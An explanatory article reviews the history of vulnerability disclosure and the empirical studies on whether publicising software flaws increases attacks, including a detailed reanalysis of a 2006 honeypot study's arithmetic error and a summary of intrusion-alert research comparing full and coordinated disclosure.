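# Vulnerability disclosure: does publicising security flaws lead to more attacks?

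## What does it mean to disclose a security flaw, and how could that change the number of attacks?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone do something the owner did not permit, such as read other people's mail or take over the machine. Many are ordinary programming mistakes. Disclosure means making the existence or details of such a flaw public. The people who run the software learn what they need to fix, but people who want to break in also learn what to try. Programmers, companies and governments have argued since the late 1980s about which group gains more, for much of that time with very little data.

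### The life of a flaw

Version 3.0.0 of Apache James, a free mail server, had a flaw that let someone with an ordinary account on the machine run commands with the mail server's rights. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) traces the flaw from early August 2017, when an empty record appeared under the number CVE-2017-12628. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities, which identifies each flaw by number. Outsiders could learn nothing from the empty record, and because organisations often reserve numbers in advance, it does not prove that anyone knew of the flaw by then. On 19 October the developers put version 3.0.1, which removed the flaw, in a public software repository, and at 23:14 that night they announced it as a security release.

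The earlier steps usually leave no public trace. A programmer makes the mistake, someone finds it, and the finder tells the vendor (the company or volunteer project that maintains the software). For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident centre, gathered the open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of real attacks. None of the records showed when the vendor was told. They did include 362 discovery dates, nearly all from the Linux distributor Red Hat, but those dates show when Red Hat heard of the flaw, and more than half of them fall after the public announcement.

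A patch, the change that removes a vulnerability, protects nobody until someone installs it. Willis (2025) calls the delay between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap". Willis also points to an earlier delay, which arises because much software contains code from other developers. The original developers may have a fix ready before the companies that build on their code ship it to users.

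Disclosure can fall almost anywhere in this sequence. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) explains that a developer of the Firefox browser writes a security patch, has colleagues review it, and adds it to a public code repository before users receive the update. The announcement usually comes with the update, but sometimes weeks later. Anyone who reads the repository can therefore spot the flaw before the announcement. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has marked it as a security fix. Some vendors never mention the flaw. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with four partner agencies, advises against these "silent fixes" because users are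 much less likely to install an update when they don't know what it repairs.

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Researchers often publish a demonstration, known as proof-of-concept code, to show that a flaw is real. Exploitation in the wild is the use of a flaw against real systems without their owners' consent. A flaw exploited in the wild before public disclosure is a zero-day, and one first exploited afterwards is an n-day. Usage varies, which changes the counts of zero-days and n-days. In *SoK* (2025), a survey of automatic methods for repairing flaws, a vulnerability remains a zero-day until the vendor releases a patch. If a researcher announces a flaw on Monday, criminals first use it on Tuesday and the vendor patches it on Wednesday, the flaw is an n-day by the first definition but a zero-day by the one in *SoK*.

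A CVE number lets people in different organisations be sure they mean the same flaw, but its date is a poor guide to when the flaw became public. *A Case Study on Software Vulnerability Coordination* (Ruohonen, Rauti and colleagues, 2020) examined more than five thousand CVE numbers that open-source developers obtained through a mailing list between 2008 and 2016. The flaw had almost always been found, disclosed and patched by the time a request for a number reached the list.

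### Silence, coordination or full disclosure

A person who finds a flaw in someone else's software can keep quiet about it. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains that some finders do so hoping attackers will never discover the flaw. Other finders intend to use the flaw or sell it. Some vendors also prefer silence because it spares them bad press.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Until then, the few who know about the flaw keep it secret under an agreed embargo. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, often with exploit code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. Between these two approaches, a vendor may warn only its own customers, or a finder may announce that a flaw exists and explain how to work around it but withhold the technical details. CERT/CC calls this last practice "limited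 disclosure", but some studies use that term for all coordinated disclosure.

The US defence research agency DARPA had the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) set up in Pittsburgh in November 1988, after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the early internet. The centre worked privately with vendors before informing the public about flaws. Administrators also shared warnings among themselves. From 1989 to 1991, a semi-private mailing list called Zardoz circulated details of flaws to system administrators vetted by its owner. Hackers, whom the list was meant to exclude, soon sought its archives.

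In November 1993 Scott Chasin, frustrated with this system and with CERT in particular, started a mailing list called Bugtraq, where anyone could publish a flaw without the vendor's approval. It had about 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and over 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, its moderator for much of that period, recalled that vendors at the time weren't making patches. Goerzen and Coleman, in *Hacking Security*, describe how vendors dismissed private reports as "theoretical" and told customers that the hackers were the only threat, so hackers responded by publishing the flaws. Bugtraq's supporters knew that criminals could read the list too. They took that risk because they believed embarrassed vendors would act quickly and administrators could protect themselves in the meantime.

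The bet succeeded in one respect. By the early 2000s, software companies were hiring the people they had denounced and working out policies of coordinated disclosure with them. Some hackers disapproved, including a movement that called itself "anti-security", which doubted that public knowledge of flaws did any good and wanted exploits to stay underground. Coordinated disclosure still prevailed, and *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes it as the de facto practice today.

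That left the question of how long a finder should wait. In *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) of Google's security team observed that under the usual practice the vendor would deal with the flaw "at some later date". Google's researchers had worked that way for over a decade. According to Google's Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish whether or not a patch existed. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without a patch available to users. In 2021 it began waiting a further 30 days to publish the technical details when vendors met the deadline, to give users time to install the patch (Willis, 2021).

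Project Zero no longer allows those extra days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November 2026 that it would publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they had been fixed, and would shorten the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. She argues that language models help attackers find the same flaws independently and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models find flaws in other organisations' software, will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest from January 2027. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected that the people who maintain software will eventually burn out and give up.

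Some maintainers have begun to doubt embargoes. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley told an open-source security list that he was tempted to assume others could trivially find any flaw a language model had helped to find, and to stop embargoing such reports. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) replied that other maintainers receiving similar floods of reports seemed to agree. That spring, Hyunwoo Kim arranged a five-day embargo with Linux distributors over a flaw he called Dirty Frag. Within hours, other people who had found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready (The Decoder, *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*).

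### What "more attacks" can mean

Publishing a security flaw can lead to more attacks because people who could never have found the flaw themselves can now read where it is, and perhaps copy code that exploits it. Publication can also reduce attacks by prompting defenders to act. It puts public pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw quickly, and there is evidence that disclosure does speed up patches. Owners learn that they should install the update, and network administrators can block suspicious traffic or switch off the affected feature.

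Project Zero has argued that publishing the occasional unfixed flaw makes little short-term difference to attackers, because a typical report covers only one of the flaws that a real attack needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have managed without the report. The team is defending its own policy, and its argument depends on exploits being hard to write. Silvanovich now thinks it is reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as they see the patch. She also accepts that delay still gives users some protection in the short term, which is why the deadlines shrink in steps.

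Whether disclosure brings "more attacks" also depends on what one counts. There are at least five candidates:

- attempts per machine, or how often someone tries the flaw against a given computer;
- the share of targets attacked, meaning the fraction of machines or organisations that face at least one attempt;
- the time to the first attack;
- the number of flaws ever exploited, out of all those known;
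- the harm done, which depends on how many attempts succeed and what each success costs the victim.

Disclosure can increase the number of attempted attacks while reducing the number that succeed, as an invented example shows. A researcher and a criminal gang independently find the same flaw in a program that runs on 10,000 servers. If the researcher says nothing, the gang starts work on day 40, picks 300 servers that hold something valuable, tries each once and gets into all of them. If the vendor instead announces the flaw on day 0 and releases a patch with it, dozens of groups write exploits and start scanning the whole internet on day 3. Each server receives 20 attempts, or 200,000 in total, but automatic updates have already repaired 9,900 of the servers, so the attackers get into only the other 100.

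| Measure | Flaw stays secret | Flaw announced with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per server | 0.03 | 20 |
| Share of servers attacked | 3% | 100% |
| First attack | day 40 | day 3 |
| Flaws exploited | 1 | 1 |
| Break-ins | 300 | 100 |

Disclosure has raised the number of attempts more than six-hundredfold and brought the first attack forward by five weeks, but it has cut break-ins by two thirds. That reduction depends on fast patching. If the updates had reached only 9,000 servers by day 3, the attackers would have broken into 1,000, and disclosure would have increased break-ins too. With these numbers, disclosure reduces break-ins only if more than 97% of servers are patched in time. The number of break-ins is also only a rough measure of harm, because the gang chose its 300 victims for their value, while the sweeping groups took whatever they could get. The number of exploited flaws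 stays at one only because the gang already knew about the flaw. If no attacker had known about it, publication would have raised that number from zero to one.

A finding about one of these quantities may not hold for another. The first direct measurement of the effect of disclosure, a honeypot study from 2006, covered the frequency of attacks, which can rise while the damage falls.

### How researchers count attacks

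A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate use, so its operator can treat any traffic that reaches it as suspect. This makes it good at catching indiscriminate sweeps. In the example above, a honeypot running the program would log about 20 attempts after the announcement. In the secret version it would almost certainly log none, because the gang picks servers with something worth stealing. A honeypot also has to imitate the right software, and it records attempts on a machine that nobody depends on. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy add that it shows only when an attack first reached its own sensors after its operator began watching for that attack, so the flaw may already have been in use elsewhere for months.

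Intrusion-detection systems monitor the traffic of real organisations and raise an alert when something matches a signature, a stored pattern of a known attack. They cover machines that hold real data, and a security company that monitors many clients can work out what share of them attackers have targeted. However, false alarms are common, and an alert doesn't show that the attack worked. A worse problem for studying disclosure is that there is usually no signature for a flaw until someone has described it. The count of alerts therefore starts near zero and is almost certain to rise once the flaw is public, partly because the systems can now detect attacks they would have missed before.

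Antivirus telemetry, the reports that security programs send from customers' computers to their maker, can partly solve this problem. If the maker keeps a history of the files that arrived on those computers, researchers can search it after a disclosure for attacks that nobody recognised at the time. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş did this in 2012 with data from 11 million computers and, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report, identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. That is a small number to base averages on, and the method also misses attacks that leave no malicious file behind, attacks on devices such as routers that run no antivirus program, and campaigns aimed at a few dozen victims who are not customers.

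Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities are the easiest source to use, but they are also the most easily misread. CISA and the security firm VulnCheck each publish a list of flaws for which they have seen evidence of exploitation. A flaw gets one entry however many companies were attacked through it, so a catalogue can help to count exploited flaws but doesn't measure attempts per machine or harm. A flaw is also listed only if the publisher notices the exploitation and chooses to include it, and CISA bases its choices on the needs of US federal agencies.

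The exploitation dates are the weakest part of the evidence. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could date the exploitation of 3,756 flaws, but for 2,401 of them they used the day a catalogue listed the flaw. CISA listed 287 flaws on 3 November 2021 because its catalogue opened that day. Only 875 dates came from a first detection by a honeypot or similar sensor. Altogether, 1,041 dates fell on days when someone had listed or imported a backlog, so in many cases the attacks had begun years earlier.

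Errors in such data can look like findings. In the pair's first run, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code in Exploit-DB, a public archive. A collecting program had recorded these as attacks. Correcting this reduced the number of flaws apparently "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86. Another catalogue had copied the publication time of the CVE record into 375 of its entries as if it were a listing date. If the pair had accepted those times, the number of apparent zero-days in their final data would have more than doubled, and most would have qualified by only a fraction of a second.

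None of the four instruments measures flaws that stay secret well. If a gang uses a flaw for years and nobody identifies it, people may discover the break-ins but can't attribute them to that flaw. CERT/CC likewise notes that data on the outcomes of a policy of silence are hard to find because the flaws are hidden from public view. Studies that compare disclosure with silence therefore need a substitute for flaws that stay secret, usually flaws that were secret for a while and became public later.

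## What did the first direct measurement find?

The earliest evidence comes from *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000), which used victims' reports to count confirmed break-ins each month for the three flaws that appeared most often in CERT/CC's incident files between 1996 and 1999. One flaw was in phf, a small program that came with popular web servers and let visitors search a staff directory. Jennifer Myers posted the flaw to Bugtraq on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several advisories explained how to fix it. Reported break-ins stayed low until August, two months after the first known script that automated the attack, and continued until November 1998. For all three flaws, patches were available at least a month before sites reported break-ins. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, and not disclosure alone, set off the mass intrusions. They added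 that nobody can script an attack on a flaw without knowing about it, so disclosure may still have been an indirect cause.

Three notorious flaws can't show what would have happened if nobody had published them. The counts also depend on victims noticing a break-in and reporting it. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) avoided relying on victims by recording attack traffic on decoy machines. They also compared public flaws with flaws that were still secret at the time. An earlier working paper by a larger team, also at Carnegie Mellon University, had reported that disclosure makes attacks more frequent and that the frequency then declines (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004, *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*). The 2006 results are less clear, partly because of an arithmetic error.

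### When an attack is worth the trouble

Arora and colleagues begin with a model of an attacker deciding whether to attack. The attacker must first write or obtain an exploit, at a cost that varies from person to person. Each attempt then costs a small amount, c, and the attacker can make at most κ attempts, on machines chosen at random. If a share n of all machines has the flaw, and the owners of a share θ of those have patched it, an attempt succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Each success brings a gain, ρ. Making all κ attempts is therefore worth κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c), before the cost of the exploit. Anyone who can get an exploit for less than that makes all κ attempts, and everyone else makes none.

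An example with invented figures shows how patching deters attacks in this model. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $200, one machine in ten has the flaw, and an attacker can make ten attempts at $5 each. Before anyone patches, an attempt brings in $20 on average, so ten attempts net $150, and anyone who can get an exploit for less than that will attack. When 70% of the vulnerable machines are patched, an attempt brings in only $6 on average, and ten attempts net $10. At 75%, an attempt brings in no more than the $5 it costs, so nobody attacks even with a free exploit.

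To get the total number of attacks, the model adds up all the attackers:

attacks = N · m · κ · F(κ(ρn(1 − θ) − c))

N is the number of potential attackers and m is the share of them who know about the flaw. F is the share of those whose exploit costs less than a run is worth. (The article misplaces ρ in one version of this expression and omits it from another, but its definition of profit leads to the one above.)

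Publication mainly raises m, the share of potential attackers who know about the flaw. Suppose there are 1,000 potential attackers who can make ten attempts each. Before publication only 1% know about the flaw, but those ten people are mostly experts who found it themselves, so F, the share of them who can exploit it easily enough, is 0.8. That gives 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.8 = 80 attempts. After publication half of the attackers know. Many of the newcomers can't write an exploit and some owners have taken precautions, so F drops to 0.3, but the total still rises to 1,000 × 0.5 × 10 × 0.3 = 1,500. Once most owners have installed a patch, F might drop to 0.05, which leaves 250 attempts. That is five sixths fewer than just after publication, but still about three times as many as before it. If patching had cut F to 0.01 instead, there would be 50 attempts, fewer than before publication.

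A patch can also increase the number of attacks. Attackers can study it to see what the vendor changed, which makes an exploit easier to develop and raises F. If the flaw was secret until then, the patch raises m too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't determine which effect is larger. The model also leaves out attackers who choose their victims instead of trying machines at random.

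### Fourteen decoys and 328 flaws

The attack data came from 14 honeypots that members of the Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, ran at two locations. The machines used Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and Windows. Arora and colleagues had complete recordings of the traffic to and from them for nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, or 58 days in all.

Arora and colleagues picked 328 flaws at random from a public database of about 6,000, searched the recorded traffic for signatures of attacks on each one, and counted each match as one attempt. Because they had stored the traffic, they could use a signature written after a flaw became public to look for earlier attacks, which live intrusion-detection systems can't do. But some signatures rely on features such as the port that a packet was sent to, so an attempt on an old, well-known flaw might match the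 signature of a similar one that was still secret. They don't report checking how often this happened.

In each period, the researchers classed every flaw as "secret" (neither announced nor patched), "published" (public but not yet patched) or "patched" (public and patched). At the start, 38 flaws were secret, 80 were published and 210 were patched. By the end, 5 were secret, 79 were published and 244 were patched.

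The 328 flaws, each tracked over nine periods, give 2,952 observations. Attackers tried only 44 of the flaws, and only 153 observations, about 5%, contain any attack. Some of the observations without attacks probably reflect the limits of honeypots more than the behaviour of attackers. The largest category in the sample, with 202 flaws, is application software. Arora and colleagues give the example of a program for fetching files from other computers. An attacker usually exploits such a program when its user connects to a hostile server, and a honeypot has no user to do that. Consistent with this, flaws in applications were much less likely to draw attacks (6%) than flaws in operating systems (21%).

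### Estimates that point in opposite directions

Arora and colleagues estimated the effects of publishing and patching in several ways. Every row of this table except the last gives the change in the number of attempts to exploit one flaw, per honeypot per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | Patching a flaw that is already public | Publishing and patching a secret flaw together |
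|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | −0.10 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Regression adjusting for the kind of software | +0.17 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| Before-and-after averages, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Fixed-effects regression | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |
| Tobit regression | a sharp rise | about 31 fewer | a spike, then a decline |

The raw averages are 0.55 attempts a day for secret flaws, 0.45 for published ones and 0.07 for patched ones. These averages compare different flaws, so they don't show how publishing or patching a flaw changes how often it is attacked. Most of the patched flaws were years old, and few attackers still cared about them. Suppose nine old patched flaws draw no attacks, while a newer flaw draws 0.2 a day as a secret and 0.5 after its patch. The ten patched flaws then average 0.05, so patched flaws look safer than secret ones even though the only flaw that changed status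 was attacked more often afterwards. Adjusting for the kind of software doesn't solve this problem, because two flaws in the same operating system can still differ in age and in how useful they are to an attacker.

A fixed-effects regression deals with the problem by comparing each flaw with itself. It estimates how attacks on a flaw differ from that flaw's own baseline after its status changes, adjusting for the period. Arora and colleagues regard this as the more reliable of their two simple regressions. They estimate that a flaw attracts 0.28 fewer attacks a day while secret than after it has been patched, and 0.17 fewer while published but unpatched. Publishing therefore adds about 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch adds a further 0.17.

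The margins of error are wide. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate might be off by chance, is 0.14 for the first figure and 0.09 for the second. The 0.11 has no standard error. These estimates also depend entirely on flaws whose status changed, and only 33 flaws stopped being secret while the honeypots were recording. Nearly two thirds of those did so between the March and September recordings of 2003, when attacks on all three groups fell almost to nothing, so the regression has to separate the effect of publication from the general fall in attacks.

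The Tobit regression is a method for data with many zeros. It assumes that every flaw has an underlying attractiveness to attackers, which shows up as recorded attacks only when it is high enough. Arora and colleagues also let attacks rise or fall with the time since publication and since the patch. In this model, published flaws without patches receive the most attacks, new flaws receive more than old ones, and attacks on a public flaw fall steeply after a patch and then gradually rise.

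The Tobit results look odd next to the data. In one of the plotted examples, a published flaw still attracts about 35 attacks per honeypot per day a year after its announcement, nearly 80 times the raw average for published flaws. The reported group averages imply that even the 153 observations containing attacks average only about four a day. Yet Arora and colleagues say that attacks on what they call a typical flaw rise from about 5 a day to about 5.2 when it is published. The units are also unclear. They define the time since publication in days, but the formula would then predict thousands of attacks a day after a year, so they presumably used months.

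The spike at publication is a guess, made by fitting a curve to flaws that had mostly been public for years and extending it back to day zero. The youngest unpatched flaw to draw an attack had been public for 95 days, and the average one for 899. The sample included at least one unpatched flaw that was only 23 days old, but nobody attacked it. The honeypots therefore recorded no attacks on unpatched flaws in the first three months after publication. There is slightly more evidence for patched flaws, since one of them drew an attack within about ten days of publication.

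### A wrong sign in the averages

The before-and-after figures seem the most direct answer, and they show the largest effect of publication outside the Tobit model. Arora and colleagues calculated them from the average number of attacks on each group in each period. For each step from one period to the next, they subtracted the change for secret flaws from the change for published ones, so that a general rise or fall in attacks would cancel out. The eight results average +0.74. The same calculation for patched and published flaws gave −0.48.

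One of those steps has the wrong sign in the article's table. Between the third and fourth periods, both in January 2003, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the table lists the change as +1.96 instead of −1.96.

The error is in the change, not in the averages, because weighting each period's average by the number of flaws published in it gives an overall mean of 0.45, exactly the mean that Arora and colleagues report elsewhere. If attacks had risen by 1.96, the fourth average would have been 4.20 and the overall mean about 0.89.

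There are smaller slips in three other rows. Here are the printed effects of publishing beside the ones that follow from the averages:

| Period | Attacks on published flaws | Attacks on secret flaws | Effect of publishing, as printed | Effect, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 2.38 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | +2.58 | +2.58 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 0.21 | +1.66 | +1.61 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.30 | +1.87 | −2.05 |
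| 5 | 0.58 | 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.008 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.003 | +0.005 | +0.005 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.006 | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| Average | | | **+0.74** | **+0.27** |

The eight printed effects add up to 5.91. Changing +1.96 to −1.96 lowers the total by 3.92 to 1.99, and the average to +0.25. Correcting the smaller errors as well brings the average to +0.27. For patching a public flaw, the printed effects add up to −3.80, an average drop of 0.48 attacks a day. The same sign correction adds 3.92, which raises the total to +0.12 and the average to +0.02, so the printed drop came entirely from the wrong sign.

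Publishing flaws still appears to increase attacks, but the corrected effect is about a third of the printed one and could easily be due to chance. The printed effect was a little more than twice its standard error of 0.33, which researchers usually take as a sign that a result isn't just noise. The corrected effect is smaller than that standard error.

The remaining +0.27 comes almost entirely from one week in November 2002. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so adding up the steps cancels the middle periods and leaves only the first and last. Attacks on published flaws fell by 0.21 over the whole study, from 0.22 to 0.01. Attacks on secret flaws fell by 2.37, from 2.38 to 0.006. The difference is 2.16, or 0.27 per step over eight steps. Publication appears to raise attacks because secret flaws drew so many attacks in the first week and hardly any at the end.

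That first figure of 2.38 has a standard error of 2.22. One would expect an error that large if a single flaw out of the 38 drew almost all the attacks, at around 90 a day on each honeypot. Without the week of those attacks, the average effect of publishing becomes −0.06. Leaving out that week also cuts the mean for secret flaws from 0.55, the highest of the raw averages, to 0.16, well below the 0.45 for published flaws. A burst of that size against an unannounced flaw is strange, because people who hold a secret flaw have good reason not to use it on random machines. It seems at least as likely that the signature matched traffic meant for some other flaw.

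Even with the arithmetic corrected, the calculation doesn't isolate the moment of publication. A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that receives some treatment with the change in a group that doesn't. Here, that would mean following flaws as they went from secret to published and comparing them with flaws that stayed secret. Arora and colleagues describe their method in roughly those terms, but their table only subtracts each group's average in one period from its average in the next, and most flaws in the published group had been public for years. The result shows whether attacks on long-public flaws grew faster or slower than attacks on flaws that were still secret. It could miss a jump in attacks on the day of an announcement.

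None of this affects the regressions, which Arora and colleagues ran on the individual observations, but the correction removes one of the contradictions between their methods. According to the printed averages, patching a public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day, while the fixed-effects regression estimated an increase of 0.17. The corrected averages show practically no change, which is compatible with a small increase. For publishing and patching a secret flaw together, the recalculated average is +0.29, almost the same as the regression's +0.28. But the recalculated average falls to about +0.01 without the week in November, so the agreement adds little confidence.

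### Sixteen days or forty

Arora and colleagues also found that when a vendor released a patch with the announcement, the first attack came an average of 16 days later. Without a patch, the average was 40 days. They infer that patches give attackers new information, which helps them build exploits faster.

The inference is plausible, since a patch shows exactly which lines the vendor changed, but the two averages support it only weakly. In the recordings, no unpatched public flaw was attacked until it was 95 days old, so flaws that were still unpatched when attacked can't average 40 days. The 40-day group might include flaws that were announced without a patch and attacked only after receiving one some weeks later. In that case, the average doesn't show how long attackers need when they have no patch to study.

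The recordings were also poorly suited to timing first attacks. They cover 58 days out of roughly 13 months, with a gap of several months between May and September 2003. If a flaw became public in June and attacks began in July, the honeypot data would show at best that someone was attacking it in September. Even accurate dates wouldn't prove that the patch caused any change in attacks. Vendors may be quicker to fix serious flaws in popular programs, and attackers would want to use those flaws first anyway.

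### How much weight the study can carry

Arora and colleagues acknowledge several of the study's limits. They call their sample small, because attackers tried only 44 of the flaws. They counted attempts but did not know how many would have succeeded or what damage they would have done, so they accept that more attacks may not have meant more damage. They also note that honeypots may over-represent simple attacks and miss targeted ones.

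Fourteen addresses is also a very small sample. A group that scanned a random 1% of the internet would have only about a 13% chance of reaching any of them. The honeypots would reliably catch a worm that tried every address it could find, but they would miss most smaller campaigns. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, point out that decoys at single addresses receive limited traffic. They too matched signatures against recorded traffic, but they used short-lived cloud servers whose addresses kept changing. This gave them about 30,000 addresses a day and 5 million over two years, and they identified attacks on 63 newly published flaws.

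The study is still an advance on counting reported break-ins. It used a random sample of flaws instead of three famous ones, included flaws that were secret at the time, and kept the traffic so that earlier attacks could be examined using later knowledge. Its best evidence that disclosure brings more attempts is a fixed-effects estimate that attacks increase by 0.28 a day when a secret flaw becomes public and patched. That estimate is twice its standard error, but ordinary standard errors aren't very reliable when one or two flaws can dominate a whole period. The evidence is weaker for flaws published without a patch, and the study doesn't reliably show whether a patch for a public flaw raises or lowers the number of attacks.

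People still cite the study more confidently than its data justify. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a study of flaws that companies found with AI, cites it for the claim that both disclosure and the release of a patch make attacks more frequent in the short run. The fixed-effects estimates do point that way, but the data are thinnest for the short run. The article also contains a figure of −0.48 that seems to support the opposite conclusion about patches, but the minus sign is an error. Firmer conclusions required data from many more than 14 machines, which later researchers obtained from the intrusion-detection alerts of real companies.

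## Does full disclosure bring more attacks than telling the vendor first?

Most people who report a flaw expect it to become public eventually, but they decide whether the vendor should hear about it before attackers do. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared the attacks that followed each choice. They used 2.4 billion alerts generated in 2006 and 2007 by intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms, all clients of one American security company. They took details of each flaw from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue that adds severity scores and other information to the CVE list.

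That is about 3,400 alerts per firm per day. Few can have come from someone targeting that particular firm. Most presumably came from automated sweeps, and some were false alarms.

### Three ways to describe a wave of attacks

Mitra and Ransbotham describe a race between attacks and countermeasures, such as patches, as both spread through the population of firms after a flaw becomes public. According to Bhattacharya's course summary of the article, they track the cumulative numbers of systems attacked and protected and derive their hypotheses from these. They test the hypotheses with three statistical models.

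The first model fits a curve to the number of firms attacked so far. Such curves are usually S-shaped: a few firms at first, then many in quick succession, then a levelling off as attackers run out of unprotected targets. A standard version is

firms attacked by day t = P / (1 + e^(−R(t − D)))

P is the number of firms that attackers eventually reach, R is the speed of the spread, and D is the day by which they have reached half of P. Suppose, using invented figures, that attacks on a fully disclosed flaw have P = 220, R = 0.2 and D = 20, and attacks on a coordinated one have P = 200, R = 0.15 and D = 40. By day 30, attackers have reached 194 firms through the first flaw and only 36 through the second. By day 100, the totals are 220 and 200. Full disclosure mostly brought the attacks forward and added only 20 firms to the total, but someone who looked only at the first month would think it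 had multiplied the victims by five.

The second model estimates the risk that a firm suffers its first attack through a given flaw on a given day, provided it has escaped until then. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. In a Cox model, the type that Mitra and Ransbotham used, it has the form

hazard on day t = h₀(t) · e^(βx)

Here x is 1 for full disclosure and 0 for coordinated disclosure, and other characteristics of the flaw enter the formula in the same way. The baseline h₀(t) can follow any pattern, so researchers don't have to assume how the risk of attack changes over time. They estimate e^β, the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that, on any given day, firms not yet attacked face a 50% higher risk after full disclosure than after coordinated disclosure. The model can also use firms that had not been attacked when the records ended, without assuming that they never would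 be.

The first two models treat a firm that saw one attempt the same as a firm that saw ten thousand. The third, a Poisson regression, estimates the number of attacks.

### Sooner and wider, but about as many

Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and the risk of a first attack was higher. The total number of attacks was about the same, but they came earlier in the life of the flaw. The two researchers later wrote on the blog LSE Business Review that the attacks also ended sooner.

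If the same number of attacks reaches more firms, each targeted firm faces fewer on average. That doesn't mean the damage is smaller, because an alert doesn't show whether an attack worked. Damage also depends on when the attacks happen and how many machines owners have patched by then. A thousand attempts on random machines produce 700 break-ins if owners have patched 30% of machines, but only 200 if they have patched 80%. Earlier attacks could therefore do more harm even if the total stays the same, unless owners also patch earlier.

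An earlier version of the study found a slightly different effect on volume. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, presented at a workshop in 2011 and published in 2013) also used alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. It found that immediate disclosure reduced the delay before attacks spread, slightly increased the share of firms reached and slightly decreased the volume of attacks. A conference paper between the two, *The Effects of Information Disclosure Policy on the Diffusion of Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2012), again reported faster spread and a higher risk of first attack. All three versions therefore found the same effect on timing, but they aren't independent confirmations. The effect on volume was slightly negative in one version and absent in another, so it is probably small, and its direction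 is uncertain.

The 2015 article adds that full disclosure made more difference when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately concentrate on busy periods, when security staff are spread over many flaws. Even without such planning, attacks that start early will find more open targets if overworked administrators take longer to reach each flaw. Either explanation would make the result more important in 2026, when AI tools sharply increased the number of reports.

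The study compares two ways of publishing a flaw. Every flaw in it had become public, so it can't show how publishing affects attacks compared with silence. Mosk cites it for the broader claim that disclosure makes attacks come earlier in a vulnerability's life, which may well be true, but the study can't establish that.

### Why an early end matters

In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, the blog post mentioned above, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) argue that the earlier end of the attacks indicates that full disclosure also gets countermeasures into place sooner, since attackers give up on a flaw when exploiting it stops working. Coordinated disclosure gives defenders a head start but may hide how urgent the problem is. They present their results as a measure of the harm from full disclosure that defenders can use to plan, not as a case for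 telling the vendor first.

They didn't recommend full disclosure either. According to notes on the blog rud.is from the 2011 talk, the speaker told a questioner that the data did not support immediate disclosure for all flaws. According to the 2016 post, the burden may fall more heavily on poorer or less sophisticated people, and disclosure may help defenders less when they are already overloaded.

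The earlier end of attacks under full disclosure doesn't by itself show that defenders responded faster. If full disclosure moved the whole wave of attacks forward by three weeks, the wave would end three weeks earlier even if defenders did nothing differently. Bhattacharya's summary partly addresses this problem. It reports that a fully disclosed flaw was useful to attackers for a shorter time, with more intense activity during that time, so the wave was narrower as well as earlier. Faster defence could explain the narrowing, but so could a published exploit that let many attackers start on the same day and lose interest at about the same time.

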